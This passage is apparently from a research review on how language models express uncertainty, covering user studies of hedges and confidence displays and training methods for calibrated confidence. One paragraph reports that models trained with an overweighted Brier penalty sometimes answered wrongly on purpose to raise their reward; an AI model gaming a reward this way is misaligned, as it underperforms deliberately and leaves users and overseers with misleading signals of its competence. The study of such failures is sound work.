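| Is more selective | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 76 | 50 points |

The second and third people both accept 60 answers, so they would look equally cautious in a study that counted only acceptances. But the second makes fewer good decisions than the person who accepts nearly everything. The last column is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is J from the section on abstention, applied to a person instead of a model.

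A general fall in trust can still look helpful if the model is usually wrong. If the model gave only 40 right answers out of 100, the second person would make 48 good decisions and the first would make 42. Almost any warning would seem to work in such an experiment, so interpreting the results depends on knowing the model's accuracy.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of expressing doubt. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer, and let everyone search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were right. In one group, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In another, half opened with impersonal doubt, such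 as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The third group saw answers that expressed no doubt.

| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

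When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less, were less confident and were less willing to use it, but their accuracy rose by about nine points. A general fall in trust can't explain the higher accuracy, because half of the AI's answers were right. If people had disagreed with it more often regardless of whether it was right, their gains and losses would have cancelled out. In a further analysis, Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but still accepted some.

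People couldn't have used the hedges to tell which answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. The most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people used their own web searches for 34% of their responses to hedged answers, compared with 23% for unhedged answers. But they were about equally accurate on both kinds (75.7% and 73.6%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. Kim and colleagues found no clear difference in web searching between the groups as a whole, so this explanation remains unproven.

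People without the AI did at least as well as those who saw it express doubt in the first person. The hedges therefore mostly undid the harm done by an AI that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, random hedges could easily make people worse off, because more of the hedges would fall on correct answers.

The impersonal wording had weaker effects than the first-person wording, and none of its differences from the no-doubt group were statistically significant. It may still have worked, though. People who saw it agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, and their overall agreement and accuracy didn't differ significantly from those of the first-person group. The only clear difference between the two wordings was in people's willingness to use the system.

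### An unhedged answer sounds confident

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how much people rely on a model's answer when particular phrases introduce it. They asked 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and showed them only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I'm certain it's..." or "I'm not sure, maybe it's...". Each person then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later.

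When a reply began with a doubtful phrase, people looked up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on nearly 90% of replies that began with a confident phrase and nearly 90% of plain replies such as "The answer is...", so leaving out a hedge had much the same effect as claiming to be certain. An instruction that gets a model to hedge only some of its doubtful answers therefore leaves the others sounding confident.

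Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions. Only 53% of the answers with a confident phrase were right, compared with 32% of those with a doubtful phrase. The phrases were somewhat informative, but not nearly enough to justify people accepting nine in ten of the confident answers.

In a second experiment, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, confident phrases always went with right answers and doubtful phrases with wrong ones. The other two groups each saw five misleading phrases in the first 20 rounds and none afterward.

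| Phrases in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in those rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded confident | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

The group with no misleading phrases made good decisions 97% of the time over all 50 rounds. Misplaced doubt harmed decisions more than misplaced confidence at first, but people shown misplaced doubt recovered fully once the phrases became accurate. Those shown misplaced confidence never quite recovered, and they began to rely slightly more often on answers with doubtful phrases, although every such answer was wrong.

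People recovered from the excessive hedging because the hedges became perfectly accurate after 20 rounds and every choice brought immediate feedback. Chatbot users rarely get either, so the recovery may not mean that too much hedging is the safer mistake. The groups were also small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless answers, which probably raised the scores.

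### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, and Zhou and colleagues made them almost perfectly accurate. A real model's hedges fall between the two. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared ideal hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty.

The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI model which pieces to place. The person sees the target pattern, and the model sees 24 similar-looking pieces. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and two pieces fit that description, the model may choose the wrong one. The model in the recordings was GPT-4.1, and only 36% of the moves chosen for the study were right.

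The researchers asked 210 people to take the role of the person giving instructions. Participants read the conversation up to one of the model's replies, rated how confident the model sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the right piece, and said what they would do next. They could accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

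- *Generic*: the model's original message, which was often vague, with the puzzle board hidden.
- *Described*: the original message plus a precise description of the piece the model had placed.
- *Hedged*: the description plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges, which a real model could not do.
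- *Self-hedged*: the description plus the same expression of doubt, placed on the moves where the model's own uncertainty was high.
- *Visible board*: the original message with the board in view.

To measure the model's uncertainty, the researchers had asked it separately how likely each available piece was to be the right one. They then calculated the entropy of those probabilities:

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

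Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece *i*. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one piece and about 3.2 when it spreads the probability evenly over 24 pieces. The Self-hedged version added doubt when entropy exceeded 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces.

| Version | How confident the model sounded (0 to 100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
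|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Described | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Visible board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The ideal hedges helped them tell the two apart about as well as seeing the board did. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, the model sounded just as doubtful, but people did much worse. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong moves, which Poelitz and colleagues call action discrimination, was 27.3 points smaller than with the ideal hedges, and they accepted wrong moves 13.8 points more often.

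People did worse because they also followed the hedges on right moves. Adding the ideal hedges to wrong moves lowered their acceptance from 59% to 34%. The Self-hedged version hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on those wrong moves and from 87% to 49% on the right ones.

In the Self-hedged version, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because 64% of all the study's moves were wrong. On these moves, the probability the model gave to its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, although it reached 0.65 over a larger set of 554 moves. The Self-hedged version was therefore close to a test of random hedging.

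Other tests in the study help explain why the model's uncertainty was a weak guide. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, errors and entropy rose steeply. When they added look-alike pieces instead, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each step, but entropy barely changed. The model often moved most of its probability from the right piece to a single look-alike, so it was wrong without being uncertain. Hedges based on entropy would warn people about vague instructions but miss many of the errors caused by look-alikes.

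A simple calculation connects these results to the earlier sections. If a hedge lowers acceptance by the same amount on right and wrong answers, and has no effect on unhedged answers, then

gain in discrimination = drop in acceptance × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

The expression in brackets is J for the hedges. The ideal hedges covered about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, and they lowered acceptance by 25 points, so the formula gives a gain of about 12 points, compared with a measured gain of 16 over the Described version. For three models, including GPT-5.5, hedging the more uncertain half of moves would cover 57% to 68% of the wrong ones and 41% to 48% of the right ones. J would then be at most 0.27, and the same drop in acceptance would yield a gain of less than 7 points. If an instruction makes a model hedge right and wrong answers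 equally often, the gain is zero however strongly people react to the hedges.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that realistic hedges can do more harm than good, but it is safer to conclude only that the hedges they tested had no detectable benefit. The 11.5-point difference between the Self-hedged and Described versions was in the direction they claim, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The task was also a game unlike most questions people ask chatbots, and participants only said what they would do and never learned whether they had judged correctly.

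The description without a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. It gave people something to compare with their own instruction. When users can check an answer themselves, telling a model to state exactly what it did or assumed may therefore help more than telling it to hedge.

### Percentages, labels and highlighted words

An application can also display a model's doubt beside the answer or mark parts of the answer as doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three such displays with no display. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them right. One group saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage on each. A third saw uncertain words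 shaded red.

None of the displays significantly changed how often people answered correctly, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Half of the AI's answers were right, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, so the displays evidently didn't make people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did change people's behaviour in other ways.

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. People may have taken the many unshaded words as a sign that most of the answer was sound, but the study didn't test this.

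The diagram of arguments made people check less. They opened a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when they saw no expression of doubt, and searched the web in 25% of cases instead of 34%. One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources, but it did not improve their judgement. They were also less confident in their own final answers than people who saw no expression of doubt.

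These results don't isolate the effect of showing doubt in more detail, because the displays also looked different, and the percentages came from asking the model while the shading came from token probabilities. The study does show that displaying doubt can reduce checking, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues saw with first-person hedges.

A much larger experiment found only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answers were wrong (one advised watering a snake plant every day). Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Others listed sources or had no indicator.

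People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, on a scale from 1 to 5. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so people barely noticed the errors, and the confidence indicator affected their ratings about as much as correctness did. The indicators couldn't have helped people spot errors, because the researchers assigned them regardless of whether the answer was right.

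Once participants learned whether the answer was right, correctness affected their trust far more than the type of indicator, which no longer had a clear effect. Trust fell slightly more after high-confidence answers (0.57 points on average) than after low-confidence ones (0.41 points). The study measured opinions about a single screenshot, not decisions, so it offers little evidence about how people would act on such indicators over time.

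### What people take "very likely" to mean

Even when a model expresses doubt in the right places, people can misread it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, and a person who believes that has little reason to check it again, even if the percentage is perfectly calibrated.

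Verbal expressions of confidence are no clearer. Zhou and colleagues found that people disagreed most about phrases of moderate confidence, such as "I believe it's...", which some participants usually relied on and others usually didn't. The average response to such a phrase may therefore describe few readers.

Models also use these words differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took from earlier psychological studies the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such expressions and calculated the probability for each expression that best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

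| Expression | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Average human reading |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "confident" | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| "I think" | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

When GPT-4o wrote "very likely", its answer was much less likely to be right than a typical reader would assume. Answers it marked with "I think" were, if anything, more likely to be right than a reader would assume. In the fitted values, "I think" ranks above "almost certain", while people rank them the other way round.

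The exact values deserve little weight because they come from one model and one set of questions, and rare expressions may have appeared only a few times. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the values would probably change on other questions. The value of exactly zero for "likely" probably reflects sparse data or rescaling, since a model is unlikely to be wrong every time it uses the word. The values also measure how often answers with each expression were right, not what GPT-4o would say the expression means.

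The values people attach to a model's words still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, so someone who took its wording at face value would have trusted its wrong answers slightly more than its right ones. Values fitted to the model on questions with known answers raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

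Telling a model which words to use therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use them the way people do. The mismatch appeared even though Duan and colleagues had given GPT-4o a list of expressions and worked examples.

### Two worries about humble-sounding models

Asking a model to admit doubt may lead people to trust it too much because it sounds honest. They may also learn to ignore its hedges if it hedges everything.

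Experiments give little support to the simplest form of the first worry, that admitting doubt makes people trust a model more. In the study by Kim and colleagues, expressions of doubt didn't make people see the system as more trustworthy, and first-person doubt made them less willing to use it. In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents, one that usually sounded confident and one that usually sounded unsure. They rated the unsure agent as less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35 for the confident one.

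A narrower claim is more plausible: if a model hedges some answers, people may take the unhedged ones as safe. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". But the puzzle experiment gave conflicting results. People who saw the Self-hedged version accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when nothing was hedged. With the ideal hedges, people accepted 37% of the unhedged wrong moves, compared with 51% when nothing was hedged. The researchers didn't test either difference separately, so it remains an inference that hedging some answers makes people trust unhedged errors more.

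The best experimental evidence for something like over-trust is the drop in checking that Villavicencio and colleagues found, but a detailed diagram caused that drop, not a humble tone. In another *Rel-A.I.* experiment, adding friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of an agent's replies made it seem much warmer and raised reliance by about 1.7%. Instructions like OpenAI's sample personality ask for both warmth and admissions of uncertainty, so the warmth could offset a little of the caution that the admissions encourage.

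Indirect evidence supports the second worry, that people discount hedges that appear everywhere. In the game with two agents, both used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but one mixed them with confident phrases and the other with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 57% of the time when the usually unsure agent used them and 52% of the time when the usually confident one did. They apparently judged each phrase against the agent's normal way of speaking, so the same words were less of a warning from an agent that often sounded unsure.

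That result falls far short of showing that people ignore constant hedging. The difference was only five points, the participants never saw the answers, and the unsure agent still varied its wording. None of these experiments put the same hedge on every answer and followed people over time. In the puzzle experiment, people kept following hedges that were barely better than random, but they never found out which ones were misplaced. With feedback, they might have learned to discount the hedges, just as participants in the 50-round game adjusted to phrases that proved accurate.

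Constant hedging may also lead people to stop using a model before they learn to ignore the hedges. In the game with two agents, 40% of participants wanted to work with the unsure agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. In data used to train models on human preferences, Zhou and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 4.5% of the texts that people preferred and 5.0% of those they rejected. The difference is small, but training on such choices could push models towards the unhedged style that an instruction to admit ignorance is meant to correct.

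## What improves calibration when an instruction is not enough

The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the model's confidence. If its confidence scores rank answers well but are too high or too low overall, rescaling them is a simple fix. If the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, rescaling can't help, and it is necessary to use another signal or train a model.

### Rescaling confidence that ranks answers well

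The lookup table from the section on testing needs plenty of answers at every confidence level. A curve with two adjustable numbers, α and β, needs fewer:

new confidence = σ(α × z + β), with z = ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the stated confidence, and σ is the same function as in a probe. Take the earlier model that states 95% on answers that are right 80% of the time and 90% on answers that are right 30% of the time. The values of z are 2.94 and 2.20, and fitting the curve gives α = 2.99 and β = −7.42. The curve turns 95% into 80% and 90% into 30%. It also turns 93%, which a lookup table built from these answers would lack, into 58%. (A stated 100% makes z infinite, so testers have to cap it, for example at 99%.)

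In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) showed the open model Qwen3-14B its own answers to 2,000 trivia questions, asked whether each was true, and compared its scores for "True" and "False". Rescaling the results with a curve fitted on 500 other questions lowered the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC, which rescaling can't improve, stayed at 0.779.

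After the correction, Terven and colleagues found that only 2 of the 2,000 answers had more than 85% confidence. A score that separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well seldom justifies confidence that high, and rescaling makes this visible. Getting more usable answers at 85% requires a score that separates them better.

### Getting a better signal without training

The simplest alternative to using a model's stated confidence is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) combine the two methods in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They observe that a model may accept almost any claim about a subject it knows little about. For example, when asked about each claim separately, it might give 60% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 60% that he was born in 1990.

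The method has the model write several alternatives to its answer and rate its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, including the original, unless that total is below 1. If five birth years each get 60%, the total is 3 and the confidence in the first falls to 20%. A small language model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the original. The final score is the average of this corrected confidence and the agreement among sampled answers.

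The method lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 compared with the best competing method on TriviaQA, and by 0.092 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. With ten calls to the model, it did better than sampling agreement did with a hundred. It is less likely to help when a model is highly confident in a false answer, because the model will then reject the alternatives and repeat that answer every time.

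### Training a separate judge

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) that a good prompt is not enough to get calibrated confidence from a model, a point on which researchers disagreed that year. They tested open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on exam questions without answer options. When prompted for confidence, the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others, and their AUROC was only slightly higher.

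Kapoor and colleagues then trained copies of the models to predict whether an answer was right, using about 20,000 graded answers. Even the weakest trained model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the best prompted model. A thousand graded answers worked almost as well as 20,000. A probe on the unchanged model was not enough for these open-ended questions, so they also adjusted the model's weights using a small set of added parameters.

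Such a judge partly learns which questions are hard. When Kapoor and colleagues swapped the answers in the training data for wrong ones but kept the original grades, the judge still did about as well as a probe, though clearly worse than a judge trained on the real answers. The judge doesn't need privileged access to the model it assesses. Mistral 7B, trained as a judge, predicted Llama 2 7B's errors better than Llama 2 7B did.

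Terven and colleagues trained a similar judge on 8,000 graded answers from Qwen3-14B. AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.852. At the 85% threshold, the judge released 21% of the answers instead of 0.1%, and 11% of the released answers were wrong. Fitting a curve to the old score with the same 8,000 grades left AUROC at 0.779, so the gain came from learning new features of the questions and answers.

The judge transferred less well to another dataset, NQ-Open. It still ranked the questions usefully, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648 for the old score, but its confidence estimates were too high. Across the 65% and 85% thresholds, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and the system would have scored more points by never answering.

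### Why a Brier-type reward favours honest confidence

The model that answers can also learn to state better confidence itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding only correct answers gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed subtracting a Brier penalty:

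reward = y − (s − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 2s − s², and a wrong one earns −s². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × (2s − s²) − (1 − p) × s² = 2ps − s² = p² − (s − p)²

The last form shows that the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The model can't change p² by stating a different number, and (s − p)² is smallest, at zero, when s equals p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 when it states 60%, 0.24 when it states 95% and 0.27 when it states 30%. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Since p² grows with p, the reward also favours answers that are more likely to be right.

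The Brier penalty alone would not do that, because without the point for a correct answer, a model could get the highest possible reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. If the Brier penalty counts more than the point for correctness, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. With double the penalty, an honest attempt at a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. In their experiments, models trained with such rewards did exploit this on some questions.

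In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same reward from confidence targets. For a target t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A model that states confidence s answers for every target up to s and declines for the rest. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, declining contributes s − s². A right answer adds s, for a total of 2s − s², and a wrong one subtracts s, for a total of −s². Training on this reward therefore trains the model for all targets at once, and the user can apply a threshold afterwards.

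### What the training achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed form of ECE.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 0.715 | 0.632 | 29.1% |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 0.786 | 0.560 | 36.1% |
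| Brier-type reward | 0.902 | 0.177 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.706 | 0.160 | 68.0% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, since both models were trained with reinforcement learning and reached similar accuracy. There, the Brier-type reward improved discrimination and calibration. The small model also had a higher AUROC than GPT-5, but that comparison is less informative because different problems were hard for the two models.

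On SimpleQA, which doesn't test mathematics, training raised AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 and lowered calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. The model was right only about 6% of the time, so stating 6% confidence in every answer would have brought that error close to zero. The ability to rank answers by confidence carried over to the new subject much better than the overall level of confidence did. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reported that calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of question often stayed high after training, and that models could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

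Kapoor and colleagues' claim about prompting is too strong as a general rule, though it still describes small open models and some large ones well. In the same test, GPT-5, asked only to state its confidence, had an AUROC of 0.838 and a calibration error of 0.098 on SimpleQA, the best results of the nine models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted in the same way, had 0.556 and 0.451. GPT-5's results may also be due to training that OpenAI hasn't described, in which case the prompt only elicited an ability the model had already learned.

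*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* used the same reward on factual questions. In its main evaluation, accuracy hardly changed (34.5% before training and 35.8% after), while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 36% confidence in every answer would get a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model had learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. A second evaluation compared the training with methods that take fewer resources.

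| Method | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.357 | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.340 | 39.7% | 24.4% |
| Rescaling, better of two versions | 0.166 | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Training on example confidences, better ECE of two versions | 0.204 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Brier-type reward | 0.036 | 3.2% | 27.4% |

The third column is less impressive than it looks, because about three quarters of the answers were wrong and a model that never stated more than 50% confidence would score zero there. The two rescaling methods were variants of a fairly rigid technique that divides the model's scores by a single factor. A lookup table or the two-number curve might have come closer to the trained model's ECE, though not to its accuracy.

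The study trained a model to write the uncertainty marker mentioned earlier by giving the highest reward to right answers without the marker and deducting points for wrong answers without it. Combined with a probe, the marker flagged 88% of wrong answers, up from 15% before training. Accuracy across six question sets rose from 18% to 29%, probably largely because the share of replies with a final answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

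### Training one model to follow any confidence target

Stating a confidence target in the prompt did little to control the models discussed in the section on "I don't know". Training can use the points described in the prompt as actual rewards, most simply with one fixed set of points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer to a medical multiple-choice question, took 1 away for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". A model with 2 billion parameters declined 7% of the questions when that reward was −0.25, 78% when it was zero and all of them when it was 0.3. It had been getting 47% right. When declining earns zero or more, answering scores better on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model that could barely tell which questions it would get right would do best by declining them all.

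A 4-billion-parameter model was more selective. At a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell from 33% of the questions to 10%, and its right answers fell from 68% to 48%. On open-ended maths problems, the smaller model almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so training had few such answers to reinforce.

Changing the target with this method means training another model. Wu and colleagues first tried to avoid this by giving a single model a random target with each question, stating it in the prompt, and applying the matching penalty. But the model declined to answer about as often whatever the target was, and too often even at a target of zero. They blamed the noise of training on so many targets at once.

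*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause: dividing rewards by their standard deviation usually removed the difference between confidence targets. In training, the model wrote a group of answers to each question, and each reward was adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. At a target of 50%, right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are still 1 and −1. At a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1. The difference remained only in groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and those groups were rare.

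He and colleagues dropped the division. That exposed a second problem, because the penalty of t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and questions with high targets then dominated training. They therefore multiplied every reward by (1 − t)^b, which makes the expected reward for answering

(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t)

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t, so the best decision is the same for every b. They raised b gradually from 0 to 1. The model learned to distinguish between targets when b was fixed at 0, but its refusals fluctuated sharply. It never learned to do so with b fixed at 1. In that case, a right answer is always worth one point more than a wrong one, so a group without refusals again carries no information about the target. Terven and colleagues used this version of the reward in their own reinforcement learning, which may be why they couldn't show that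 tying the reward to the target helped.

With the new method, raising the target from 10% to 90% across eight sets of questions increased a 4-billion-parameter model's refusals from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. On competition maths problems, the model responded to changes of one percentage point in the target. When it could not refuse, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained only for correctness (57.4% and 58.2%).

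The method missed some targets. It reached 81% where the target was 90%, and on obscure factual questions its accuracy was on average 38 points below target. He and colleagues also compared it, in a 30-billion-parameter model, with the Brier-type reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using stated confidence as the filter. When the two answered the same share of questions, they made about the same number of errors. The new method mainly adds control over the threshold. The model trained on the Brier-type reward stated confidence only in steps of ten points and couldn't be made as cautious.

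### Teaching a model to hedge

Training a model to hedge faithfully doesn't require an answer key, because a hedge is faithful when it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from a model for each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They measured how often the other samples agreed with each answer and added a matching phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% agreement and "very likely" for 80% to 90%. Then they trained the model on its own hedged answers.

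| Model | Asked to express uncertainty | Trained to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These numbers are cMFG scores, which alone prove little because a model can score 0.75 by hedging every answer halfway. But OLMo 2 13B mostly used phrases that expressed very high or very low confidence, and shuffling its phrases among its answers would give a score of only about 0.63. Its hedges evidently followed how often its sampled answers agreed. The score was nearly as high on two other question sets, at 0.76 and 0.77.

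Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points compared with the ordinary prompt. The wording is also a problem, because more than half of the 13B model's answers to PopQA were phrased as "impossible" or "almost impossible", and most people would read "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" as a denial. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still be confidently wrong after this training.

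### A failed attempt and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, as a percentage, how often it would answer a question correctly if sampled repeatedly. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the share of correct answers to each question became its target confidence for that question, from 5% to 95%. Cacioli registered the plan and success criteria in advance.

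The plan failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli had kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Nearly all of those questions had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to state 95% regardless of the question.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching targets to questions. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to put useful information about its errors into a single reply, and that training has to include examples of low confidence.

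Almost every reply stated either 5% or 95% confidence, so the rescue doesn't show that the model learned graded confidence. Those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence. The rescue was also unplanned and rests on a single training run. Cacioli describes the stated confidence as recovering about three quarters of the signal in the ten samples. That signal had an AUROC of 0.999, but it was a count of correct samples, which users can't get by sampling alone because it requires the answer key.

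### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Questions with known answers | Access to weights | Extra work for each new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | A few hundred | No | Almost none |
| Sampling agreement | None | No | About ten runs |
| Rating alternatives | None | No | About ten calls |
| Separate judge | About 1,000 or more | Only to the judge's | One scoring step |
| Brier-type reward or confidence targets | Typically thousands | Yes | None |
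| Training to hedge | None | Yes | None |

Methods that repeat the question need little setup but add computation to every use, while training needs most of its computation up front. Eikema and colleagues needed 15 hours to prepare their data and about 2.5 hours on one GPU to train each model. For Terven and colleagues, each judge took about 40 minutes to train and each reinforcement learning run took about two hours, although the judges saw more questions. Grading can take more work than computing. Of the 150 replies Terven and colleagues reviewed, automatic matching had marked 40 correct ones as errors, and such mistakes can distort both the training and the test.

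People who use a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, but they could use about a thousand graded answers to train an open model to judge the chatbot's replies. Kapoor and colleagues had one model assess another in this way.
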